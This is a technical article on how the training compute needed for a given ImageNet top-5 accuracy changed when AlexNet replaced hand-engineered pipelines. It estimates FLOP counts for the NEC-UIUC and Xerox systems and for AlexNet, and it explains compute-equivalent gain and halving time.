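# The compute cost of image recognition accuracy before and after deep learning

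## ImageNet accuracy, training compute and three ways a requirement can change

Image recognition, or image classification, is the task of having a computer name the object in a photograph. Until 2012 the most accurate systems used visual features designed by hand. That year AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the field's main contest by a wide margin, and neural networks have led the field since. The effect of this change on the computation needed for a given accuracy is less clear, because the new networks took a great deal of computation to train but also reached accuracies that no earlier system had reached with any amount of computation.

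### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which crowd workers checked and sorted under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. From 2010, researchers used part of it to run a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), or ImageNet challenge. The organisers describe the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Entrants received about 1.2 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "red fox" or "water bottle". They trained a system on these, ran it on separate test images whose labels the organisers withheld, and submitted its guesses for scoring.

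Under the rules that ImageNet (2010) published for the first contest, a system may offer up to five labels for each image, in order of confidence, and the image counts as correct if any of them matches. The organisers allowed several guesses because each photograph carries only one official label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system that names the apple first has not really made a mistake. In symbols,

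top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of test images and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i is right and 1 if it is wrong. Top-5 accuracy is one minus this error. Top-1 accuracy counts the first guess alone, so 60 percent top-1 is a much harder target than 60 percent top-5. The organisers at first computed both, found that they ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 used only top-5. Later research often reports top-1.

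AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal test in which five untrained people had top-5 accuracies between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. The better of two annotators who had practised on the labels had an error rate of 5.1 percent. The top-5 error of the ImageNet challenge's winning system was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, then fell to 16.4 percent with AlexNet and 6.7 percent in 2014. By 2017 it was 2.25 percent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification track.

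Comparisons across the first three years need a little care because the labels changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 labels in 2011, partly to remove scenes such as "New Zealand beach", and in 2012 they replaced 90 others with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the results comparable, since the number of labels and the approximate number of images did not change. That is reasonable for a gap of nine points but less so for a gap of one or two, because dog breeds may well be harder to tell apart than the categories they replaced. Sampling error matters less. With 100,000 test images, the organisers' 99.9 percent confidence intervals for the leading 2012 entries extend about half a point or less to either side.

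### Training compute, inference compute, time and money

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a working classifier, including any used to extract image features. Inference compute is the FLOP the finished system uses on one image.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate a network's training compute in one of two ways. The first counts operations:

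training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of images × number of epochs

A forward pass runs one image through the network, and an epoch is one trip through the whole training set. The factor of 3 arises because training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to correct the network and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of processors × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

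Utilisation is the share of the processors' peak speed that the program achieves. Papers seldom report it, and Erdil and Besiroglu often assume 0.3. If the true figure was 0.15, their estimate of training compute is double the actual amount.

A hypothetical network needs 1 billion FLOP per forward pass and trains for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images. Its training compute is 3 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its inference compute is 10⁹ FLOP per image, so it would have to classify about 324 million images before inference had used as much compute as training. On one processor with a peak of 10¹² FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.3, training would take twelve and a half days. A processor ten times faster, at the same utilisation, would cut this to 30 hours without changing the training compute.

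In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) point to DAWNBench, a public competition in which entrants cut the price of training a network to 92.9 percent top-5 accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. For the same accuracy, Hernandez and Brown measured only a tenfold fall in training FLOP. A price in dollars reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware as well as better algorithms, so they counted FLOP instead. They chose training over inference because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about how much those systems cost to run. A company that sorts billions of photographs might care more about inference.

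### A hand-engineered pipeline and a trained network

The University of Oxford's 2012 entry is a good example of the older approach, and the team called it a "conventional pipeline" in the results that ImageNet published. The program first cut each photograph into many small overlapping patches at several sizes. It described each patch in two ways, with SIFT, a hand-designed summary of the directions in which brightness changes, and with simple colour statistics. It then compared the patches with a statistical model of typical patches, built from 1,024 Gaussian (bell-shaped) components, and recorded how they deviated from it. The resulting list of numbers is called a Fisher vector, and each image had two, each about 135,000 numbers long. After compressing these, the team trained one linear classifier per label, which weighs the numbers to separate that label's images from all the others.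 The program learned the patch model and the final classifiers, but used features that people had fixed in advance.

AlexNet, which its makers entered under the team name SuperVision, took the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels as input. It was a convolutional neural network, whose early layers apply the same small grids of adjustable weights at every position in the image. Each layer works on the output of the one before. AlexNet had five such layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer, and it produced a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. In training, the program compares these probabilities with the correct label, calculates backwards through the layers how each weight contributed to the error, and slightly adjusts all 60 million weights to reduce it. Researchers call this end-to-end training, because one procedure adjusts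 everything between pixels and label. It also increases the compute needed, because the network must process every image through all its layers, forwards and backwards, in every epoch, whereas a pipeline can extract an image's features once and reuse them.

### Three hypotheses about the compute-accuracy curve

A compute-accuracy curve shows the best accuracy one method can reach with each amount of training compute, given a fixed set of training images. To draw one, researchers have to try many settings at each amount of compute and keep the best result. A single published system gives only one point on or below its method's curve, since its makers may have used more compute than that accuracy required.

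There are three hypotheses about how the curve of accuracy against training compute changed when networks replaced hand-engineered pipelines. Under the downward hypothesis, the new method needs less compute at every accuracy both methods can reach. Under the upward hypothesis, it needs more at every such accuracy, so on training compute alone it would be worth using only for accuracies the old method can't reach. Under the different-curve hypothesis, no single answer holds across the range. Either the two curves cross, or the old one reaches a plateau, where more compute barely improves accuracy, while the new one keeps rising. The first and third hypotheses can overlap, because a new method could need less compute wherever both work and also keep improving past the old one's plateau.

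The following invented numbers show the training compute, in arbitrary units, that an old method and a new one need to reach four target accuracies.

| Target accuracy | Old method | New method | Conclusion from this target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 10 | The requirement rose tenfold |
| 70% | 30 | 30 | Nothing changed |
| 75% | 3,000 | 60 | The requirement fell fiftyfold |
| 80% | Out of reach (plateau at 76%) | 150 | No ratio exists |

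Someone who tested only at 60 percent accuracy would accept the upward hypothesis, and someone who tested only at 75 percent would accept the downward one. The different-curve hypothesis is the one that fits all four rows. Suppose a contest had recorded only one entry of each kind, an old system that reached 70 percent with 30 units of compute and a new one that reached 80 percent with 150 units. The new system's fivefold compute and ten-point gain in accuracy would fit all three hypotheses, because we wouldn't know how much compute either method would have needed to match the other's accuracy.

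Erdil and Besiroglu note that crossing curves are familiar from ordinary algorithms. Suppose one program needs 1,000 × N steps for a problem of size N, and another needs N². The second needs fewer steps when N is below 1,000, but falls further and further behind above that. People with small computers would sensibly use the second program and switch to the first once their machines grew. Erdil and Besiroglu think it plausible that machine learning has gone through similar switches. They cite a small experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gave a miniature vision transformer, a much more recent design, the same compute as a 1989 network that had learned to read handwritten digits. The transformer did not perform well at that size. One experiment on digits is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if newer methods outperform older ones only at scale.

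### Compute-equivalent gain and halving time

The table's ratios have a name. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's accuracy. The definition comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who devised it for add-ons to finished language models, and it carries over easily to a change of method. Train the old method with compute C and note its accuracy. Train the new method with the same C and note its accuracy, p\*. Estimate the compute C′ with which the old method would also reach p\*. Then

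compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In the invented table, at 75 percent accuracy, C is 60 and C′ is 3,000, so the gain is 50. At 60 percent, the gain is 0.1, which is a loss. At 80 percent, C′ does not exist, so the gain is undefined, or can be treated as infinite.

The definition assumes that both methods use their compute as well as they can, which published systems may not do. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's results, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. If a new system with 60 units beats an old one with 300, the gain is at least 5. The bound is much less useful when the new system is more accurate but also uses more compute. In the imagined contest, the 150-unit system's win shows only that the gain exceeds 0.2, so there may have been no improvement.

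Because the gain can vary along the curve, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. They measured it for language models, comparing the transformer, the design behind current systems, with the older LSTM network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a lenient error threshold and 29 times as much at a stricter one. Transformers with and without post-2017 refinements differed by a nearly constant factor, so one number describes that gain. The models were small, with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and they processed text rather than images. The LSTM and transformer curves did not cross in the range tested. The experiment establishes that a change of architecture can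 produce a gap that widens with scale, in which case the gain measured at one accuracy is a poor guide to the gain at another.

Halving time puts the same idea on a calendar. It is the time in which better algorithms cut the compute for a fixed accuracy by half. If the requirement falls from C₀ to C₁ over a period T,

halving time = T / log₂(C₀ / C₁)

A fall from 8,000 units to 1,000 over 36 months is three halvings, or one every 12 months. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which they state as a halving every 16 months. The halving time also depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model gives halving times from 7.7 months for 60 percent top-1 accuracy to 0.7 months for 88 percent. The 0.7-month figure is an unreliable rate of progress because it relies on extrapolating how much compute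 early networks would need to reach 88 percent, which might be almost any amount. Halving times suit steady improvement better than a single change of method, so a compute-equivalent gain at a stated accuracy is a more natural measure of the 2012 step from pipelines to networks.

### Why researchers study this case

Changes of method in computing are rarely this well documented. The pipelines and AlexNet competed in the same year, on the same training images and hidden test labels, and the teams published descriptions of their methods. Fisher vector systems kept entering the contest until 2014, so the record also covers the old approach after it lost. ImageNet then remained in wide use, which let researchers track the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy over many years. The record is weakest on compute. The contest ranked entries by error alone, and the official 2012 results list each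 team's error rate and a description of its method, but no count of operations. Researchers have to estimate the compute used by the older systems from whatever their makers reported about processors, running times and feature sizes.

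## Reported costs of the hand-engineered systems of 2010 and 2011

Two hand-engineered systems led the ImageNet challenge before AlexNet. NEC Laboratories America and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign built NEC-UIUC, which won in 2010. The Xerox Research Centre Europe came second that year and won the classification task in 2011, according to ImageNet (2011). Neither group counted floating-point operations, but both reported enough detail for a rough estimate of training compute.

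### How the NEC-UIUC system worked

In *Large-scale Image Classification* (2011), Lin, Lv and colleagues aimed to make methods that worked on about 10,000 images work on 1.2 million. Their program first shrank each photograph so that neither side exceeded 500 pixels. It then took overlapping square patches, 16, 24 and 32 pixels wide, and described them with one or both of two hand-designed summaries. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) captures shape by recording how strongly brightness changes in each direction. A local binary pattern (LBP) captures texture by recording which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is.

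Each summary is a list z of d numbers. The next step, coding, turned z into a much longer list that makes it easier for a simple classifier to tell the labels apart. The group used two coding methods. Both start from a codebook, a set of p typical descriptors that a clustering program finds in advance.

Local coordinate coding describes a patch as a blend of the codebook entries closest to it. The program finds the nearest entries, typically 20, and chooses a weight for each so as to

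minimise ‖z − Bα‖², with the weights in α summing to 1

where the columns of B are the chosen entries. A direct formula gives the answer, so the program needs no lengthy search. The resulting code has p numbers: the 20 weights in their proper places, and zeros everywhere else.

Super-vector coding uses only the nearest codebook entry, b, but keeps more information about how the patch differs from it. The code has d + 1 places for each of the p codebook entries, or (d + 1)p numbers in total. The places for b hold a small constant and the d numbers of the difference z − b, and the rest hold zeros.

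Pooling then combined the codes of all the patches into one list for the image. For super-vectors this was a weighted average,

x = (1/n) × Σⱼ βⱼ / √ωⱼ

where n is the number of patches, βⱼ is the code of patch j, and ωⱼ is the share of the image's patches with the same nearest entry as patch j. Dividing by the square root reduces the influence of a pattern that fills much of the picture, such as sky. An average over the whole image would lose all information about where things are, so the program also pooled over several regions separately and joined the results. With 32,768 numbers per region and 8 regions, one image became a list of 262,144 numbers.

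The group extracted six sets of features in this way, with different codebooks, descriptors and regions.

| Set | Coding | Descriptors | Regions | Numbers per image | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local coordinate | HOG and LBP | 10 | 81,920 | 167 |
| 2 | Local coordinate | HOG | 10 | 163,840 | 187 |
| 3 | Local coordinate | HOG and LBP | 10 | 204,800 | 260 |
| 4 | Super-vector | HOG | 8 | 262,144 | 1,374 |
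| 5 | Super-vector | HOG and LBP | 4 | 204,800 | 1,073 |
| 6 | Super-vector | HOG | 4 | 262,144 | 1,374 |

The six sets contain 1.18 million numbers per image and take up about 4.4 terabytes (TB) in total. Local coordinate codes contain many zeros even after pooling, so they compress well. Set 3 takes up a quarter as much space as set 5, although both have 204,800 numbers per image.

For each set the group trained 1,000 linear support vector machines (SVMs) "one against all", with one SVM per label, as in Oxford's pipeline. An SVM has a weight for every feature, w, and an offset, b, and its score for an image is w·x + b. The loss on one image is

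(λ/2)‖w‖² + max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

where y is 1 if the image has the label and −1 if it does not, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The second term falls to zero once the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimises this loss one image at a time. If y(w·x + b) is below 1, the program replaces w with (1 − λη)w + ηyx, where η is the step size. Otherwise it shrinks w slightly. Each step depends on a single image, which makes the weights fluctuate, so the group used the average of w over all the steps as the final classifier. On set 5, this averaged SGD came close to its final accuracy in five epochs. Lin and colleagues estimate that SGD without averaging would have needed tens of epochs.

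The system's final prediction was a weighted sum of the scores from all six sets. It reached 52.9 percent top-1 and 71.8 percent top-5 accuracy. Results varied widely between labels. *ImageNet classification*, the contest workshop slides by Lin, Lv and colleagues, lists top-5 accuracies of 99.3 percent for odometers and 14 percent for China trees. Their best single method reached only about 65 percent top-5 accuracy overall, so nearly seven points of the winning accuracy came from combining the scores of several variants of the pipeline. Training the whole system took several times as much compute as training any one of its parts.

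### Running times and faster algorithms

Extracting one set of features took Lin and colleagues 2 to 15 seconds per image on one core of a 2 GHz Intel Xeon processor. For 1.2 million images, that is 27 to 208 days per set. The group split the work among 20 machines with six workers each and finished a set in 6 hours to 2 days.

Training the SVMs took fewer machines but more time. One epoch on set 5 took about 20 hours on three 8-core machines, each running six programs, so five epochs took about 4 days. With 12 such machines, the group trained the classifiers for all six sets within a week. The slides list about 7 days on three machines for a super-vector set, so the timings are only approximate.

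The computation would have taken far longer with the algorithms the field had been using on smaller datasets. According to Lin and colleagues' slides, sparse coding, an older relative of local coordinate coding, took about 10 minutes per image, while local coordinate coding with the same codebook took about 2 seconds. At 10 minutes per image, a single core would have needed 23 years to process the training set. The group found the faster method's accuracy comparable or better. They also tried LIBLINEAR, a standard SVM program, on an 80-gigabyte set of simpler features, but it had produced nothing useful after two weeks on an 8-core machine.

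In *Good Practice in Large-Scale Learning for Image Classification*, Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) later measured how much CPU time SGD saves. On 262 kinds of vehicle with 100 training images each, a conventional SVM solver took 11,679 CPU-seconds and SGD took 314, with about the same accuracy. The saving grew with the size of the training set. Better algorithms were already reducing the compute needed for a given accuracy before neural networks took over, so any "before" figure for 2012 depends on which year's pipeline one chooses.

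### The Fisher vector and the Xerox system

The Xerox group used Fisher vectors, as Oxford's 2012 entry did, with a mixture of N Gaussians in place of a codebook. Gaussian i has a weight wᵢ, which is the share of patches it accounts for, a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The Fisher vector of an image is the gradient of the log-likelihood of its patches. It shows which way, and how strongly, to adjust the model's parameters to fit the image better. An image whose patches are all typical would have a gradient near zero.

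Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, give the gradients for the means and standard deviations as

gμ(i) = 1/(T√wᵢ) × Σₜ γₜ(i) × (xₜ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

gσ(i) = 1/(T√(2wᵢ)) × Σₜ γₜ(i) × [(xₜ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² − 1]

where x₁ to x_T are the descriptors of the image's T patches, and γₜ(i) is the probability that patch t belongs to Gaussian i. The program applies both formulas to each number in the descriptor separately. The first shows whether the patches near a Gaussian lie above or below its mean, and the second whether they are more or less spread out than usual. Suppose a descriptor had only one number, a Gaussian had mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and a patch with value 9 certainly belonged to it. The patch would add (9 − 5)/2 = 2 to the first sum and 2² − 1 = 3 to the second.

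If each descriptor has D numbers, and the program uses N Gaussians and treats R regions of the image separately, the Fisher vector has 2DNR numbers. The factor of 2 arises because each Gaussian has a mean and a standard deviation. Sánchez and Perronnin compressed their descriptors to 64 numbers each and used 1,024 Gaussians and 4 regions, which gives 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 4 = 524,288 numbers.

The older alternative, a bag of visual words, counts how many patches belong to each Gaussian. It needs far more Gaussians to produce a list of the same length, which makes it slow because the program has to compare every patch with every Gaussian. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) compared the two on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 labels and about 10,000 images. The best bag of words used about 32,000 Gaussians and scored 56.7 percent in mean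 average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks images for each label. A Fisher vector with 256 Gaussians scored 61.8 percent and was about 128 times faster to compute.

Two small corrections account for much of the Fisher vector's accuracy. The first replaces each number with its square root, keeping the sign, which reduces the effect of patterns that recur many times in one image. The second scales the whole vector to length 1. In the same tests, they raised precision from 49.6 to 59.6 percent. They add only a few operations per number, so the gain has little to do with compute. A network trained end to end would have had to learn the equivalent from data.

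In ImageNet's published results for the 2010 contest, the Xerox system had a top-5 error of 33.6 percent (66.4 percent accuracy), more than five points above the winner's. By 2011, with longer vectors and about 10,000 patches per image, Sánchez and Perronnin reached 67.9 percent top-5 accuracy using SIFT descriptors alone. Averaging in the scores of a second system, which used colour descriptors, raised this to 74.3 percent top-5 and 54.3 percent top-1. They used the 2010 test images, so these figures are directly comparable with NEC-UIUC's 71.8 and 52.9 percent.

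The 2011 system also needed less hardware. Each of its two halves took about 3.5 days on a single machine with 16 CPUs (2 days for the features and 1.5 for the SVMs), so one server could train the whole system in about a week. In the 2013 tests on PASCAL VOC 2007, SVM training took only 2 percent of the running time. On ImageNet, which has 50 times as many labels and over 100 times as many images, it took more than 40 percent.

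### An estimate of training compute

No published source gives the following estimate. It is an original calculation from the two groups' figures and one assumption, about processor speed.

For the NEC-UIUC SVMs, it is possible to count operations. A straightforward version of averaged SGD performs five operations on the whole feature list for each image and label, and Lin and colleagues found a way to rearrange the algebra so that three suffice. Each of the three takes one multiplication and one addition per feature, which makes 6 FLOP. With 1.18 million features across the six sets, 1,000 labels, 1.2 million images and 5 epochs,

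SVM compute = 6 × (1.18 × 10⁶) × 1,000 × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 5 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This total is an upper estimate. The program can skip the zeros in the local coordinate codes, and if those three sets required no computation, the total would be 2.6 × 10¹⁶. When an image is already on the correct side of the margin, the program has to perform only the first of the three operations, which computes the score. If that were true at every step, the total would fall by another two thirds, to about 9 × 10¹⁵.

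Only the time is available for feature extraction, so its compute must be estimated by multiplying core-seconds by an assumed speed. Extracting six feature sets from 1.2 million images, at 2 to 15 seconds per set per image, takes between 1.4 × 10⁷ and 1.1 × 10⁸ core-seconds. The assumed speed is 1 to 5 billion FLOP per second (GFLOP/s), or 0.5 to 2.5 operations per cycle at 2 GHz, which is plausible for ordinary code of the time. This gives 1.4 × 10¹⁶ to 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for feature extraction. Including the SVMs, training the NEC-UIUC system took roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

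The table gives the range again after changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low end (FLOP) | High end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lowest SVM count (9 × 10¹⁵) | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| At least one set took 2 seconds per image and at least one took 15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Feature extraction ran at 1.1 GFLOP/s | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

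The SVM count matters only at the low end, where it makes up about three quarters of the total. Processor speed matters most at the high end, and two checks suggest that 5 GFLOP/s is too fast. The first uses the SVM timings for set 5. Eighteen programs took 20 hours to complete an epoch, which requires 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the formula above, so each ran at about 1.1 GFLOP/s. This may understate the processors' speed, since the programs may have spent part of the time waiting for data.

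The second check uses the Xerox system, where comparing patches with Gaussians is the most compute-intensive part of producing the vector. With 10,000 patches, 1,024 Gaussians, 64 numbers per patch and about 4 FLOP for each number compared, this step takes 2.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per image. All the feature extraction took about 2.2 CPU-seconds per image, which implies a rate of about 1.2 GFLOP/s, or somewhat more counting the operations for the descriptors. A total near 10¹⁷ FLOP for NEC-UIUC is therefore more likely than one near 6 × 10¹⁷.

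The same method gives a much smaller figure for the Xerox system of 2011. Feature extraction for its two halves took 64 CPU-days, or 5.5 × 10⁶ CPU-seconds, which at 1 to 5 GFLOP/s is 5.5 × 10¹⁵ to 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its SVMs took little compute because Sánchez and Perronnin trained each one on only some of the images. In each of 200 rounds, the SVM for a label was trained on all of that label's images, about 1,260, and an equal number chosen at random from the rest. That is about 500,000 steps per label, compared with 6 million for NEC-UIUC. At 4 FLOP per feature and step, the SVMs took about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of NEC-UIUC's. The whole system therefore took about 8 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

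The Xerox system was more accurate than NEC-UIUC's, yet it probably used between a seventh and a twentieth of the compute, if their processors ran at similar speeds. NEC-UIUC's compute is therefore a poor measure of what a hand-engineered pipeline needed for 72 percent top-5 accuracy, and using it as a baseline would overstate the efficiency gains of later systems. The Xerox result is a better baseline, although that system may also have used more compute than it needed.

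*Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, lists 1,140 CPU-hours for the SIFT half of their 2010 entry, including 960 for 500 rounds of SGD. They note that 50 rounds would have been enough without a significant loss of accuracy. That would have cut the total by about three quarters, to 276 CPU-hours.

The estimates for both systems leave out some computation. Fitting the mixture of Gaussians took the Xerox group only minutes, so the equivalent step at NEC-UIUC was probably small too. Trial runs could add more, but neither group reported how many settings it tried before the final one.

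### Storage and data loading

Storage was a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for both groups because they chose linear classifiers. The winners of smaller contests in 2007 and 2008 had used non-linear classifiers, for which the training computation grows with something between the square and the cube of the number of images. ImageNet had about 120 times as many training images as PASCAL VOC 2010, so training a non-linear classifier on it would have taken at least 14,000 times as much computation. The computation for linear classifiers grows only in proportion to the number of images, but these classifiers need very long feature lists to separate the labels well, and the lists take up a lot of storage.

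A Fisher vector with 524,288 numbers takes 2 megabytes (MB) at 4 bytes per number. Sánchez and Perronnin put the vectors for the whole 2010 dataset at about 2.8 TB, and the system needed one set for SIFT and another for colour. NEC-UIUC's largest feature set was 1.37 TB. The machines had 16 to 48 gigabytes of memory, so the training program would have had to read the features from disk in every epoch.

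Lin and colleagues calculated that reading their largest set once at 20 MB per second takes 19 hours. A disk at that speed delivers 5 million numbers per second. Training one SVM at that rate takes 30 million FLOP per second, about 3 percent of the capacity of a 1 GFLOP/s core, so the core would be idle most of the time. Adding machines does not help much if each works on different labels, because every machine still has to read every image. To reduce reading, the group had all the programs on a machine train on the same block of data at once, so that the machine read each block only once per epoch. Even so, reading set 5 at 20 MB per second would take 15 hours, and an epoch on that set took 20 hours.

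The Xerox group ran into the same limit. With uncompressed vectors of 262,144 numbers, their training program kept on average only one of the machine's 16 processing units busy, and they could not finish training in a reasonable time. They then used product quantisation, a form of lossy compression. The program splits each vector into groups of, for example, 8 numbers and replaces each group with the closest of 256 standard patterns. One byte identifies the pattern, replacing the 32 bytes that the 8 numbers took up. The program also skips any Gaussian to which no patch in the image belongs, which brings the total reduction in size to about 64-fold.

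After compression the training set fitted into 20 gigabytes of memory. The program unpacked one vector at a time, used it for an SGD step and discarded it. It now used all 16 processing units and trained the 1,000 SVMs in about five and a half hours. Sánchez and colleagues found in 2013 that 32-fold compression lowered top-5 accuracy only slightly, from 64.2 to 62.1 percent, on vectors of about 4,000 numbers, which were short enough to train on uncompressed. Compression was worthwhile because longer vectors improved accuracy by more than this loss.

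Waiting for the disk lowers utilisation, which makes FLOP estimates based on running time less reliable. The effect is small for feature extraction, because each image is quick to read and takes seconds to process. It is much larger for SVM training, where counting operations is much safer than converting running time to FLOPs.

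## Reported cost of AlexNet and the comparison with its predecessors

AlexNet's training compute is easier to estimate than that of the pipelines. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give the size of every layer and the number of epochs, which is enough to count the operations. They also give the training time and hardware, which allows a second estimate.

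### Design of the network

The program scaled each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and fed the network a 224 × 224 patch. The small grids of weights in a convolutional layer are called kernels. Each kernel produces one output at every position, which takes one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) per weight. The table applies this arithmetic to the published layer sizes.

| Layer | Kernels or units | Weights in each | Outputs | Total weights (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (millions) |
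|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 | 363 | 253,440 | 0.03 | 92 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 | 1,200 | 186,624 | 0.31 | 224 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 | 2,304 | 64,896 | 0.88 | 150 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 | 1,728 | 64,896 | 0.66 | 112 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 | 1,728 | 43,264 | 0.44 | 75 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 4,096 | 37.7 | 38 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 | 17 |
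| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4 |

AlexNet has about 61 million weights and needs about 711 million multiply-adds per image. The convolutional layers contain 4 percent of the weights but account for 92 percent of the arithmetic, because they apply each kernel at hundreds or thousands of positions.

AlexNet needed less training partly because every layer except the last used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x), where x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Earlier networks usually used a function such as tanh(x), which levels off when x is large and makes learning slow. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, a four-layer network reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh. If the same ratio had held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month instead of less than a week. Krizhevsky and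 colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it accounted for about half of AlexNet's training compute. For each training image, the program switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with probability one half, so that no unit could depend on particular other units being active. This reduced overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones.

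The team's other main method of reducing overfitting added almost no training time. The program trained on random patches of each photograph and their mirror images, which multiplied the number of possible training examples by 2,048, and it also varied the colours slightly. The computer's ordinary processor prepared these variants while the graphics processors worked on the previous batch.

Rescaling each output according to the outputs of neighbouring kernels lowered top-5 error by 1.2 points, and overlapping the regions in which the program summarised neighbouring outputs lowered it by 0.3. Removing any of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points. These effects are all much smaller than AlexNet's lead over the pipelines, though the team did not publish an accuracy for the network without dropout or without the random patches.

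### Two estimates of training compute

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network for roughly 90 epochs on 1.2 million images. One multiply-add is two FLOP, so

training compute = 3 × (2 × 0.711 × 10⁹) × 90 × (1.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The hardware gives almost the same answer. Training took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics processing units (GPUs), each with a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. With 5.5 days and a utilisation of 0.3,

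training compute = 2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × (5.5 × 86,400) × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ by GPU time. The agreement is only a rough check because the second estimate assumes that GPUs run at 33 percent of their peak speed. Working backwards from the operation count gives about 31 percent for AlexNet. Both estimates are meant to be accurate only within a factor of 2 or 3. Erdil and Besiroglu also use 4.7 × 10¹⁷, which has become the usual figure.

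Other published numbers differ mainly because of counting conventions and rounding. Hernandez and Brown list 0.77 billion FLOP per image, which implies a total of 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They probably counted each multiply-add as one operation, as some profiling programs do, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Doubling their per-image count gives a total of 5.3 × 10¹⁷. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, rounds the forward pass up to a billion multiply-adds and gets 6.5 × 10¹⁷.

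### Accuracies quoted for AlexNet

AlexNet has at least five different published accuracies. Some are for a single network and others are for the averaged predictions of several, and not all were measured on the same test images.

| System | Test images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 2010 test | 62.5% | 83.0% |
| One network | 2012 validation | 59.3% | 81.8% |
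| Five networks averaged | 2012 validation | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| One network, pretrained on extra data | 2012 validation | 61.0% | 83.4% |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them pretrained on extra data | 2012 validation | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Hernandez and Brown's retrained network | Validation | Not given | 79.1% |
| Runner-up in 2012 (Fisher vectors) | 2012 test | Not given | 73.8% |

On the hidden 2012 test images, the five-network average had a top-5 error of 16.4 percent. The seven-network average, which used extra training data, had an error of 15.3 percent. The extra data was the full ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories. A single network trained only on the contest images was about eight percentage points ahead of the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers.

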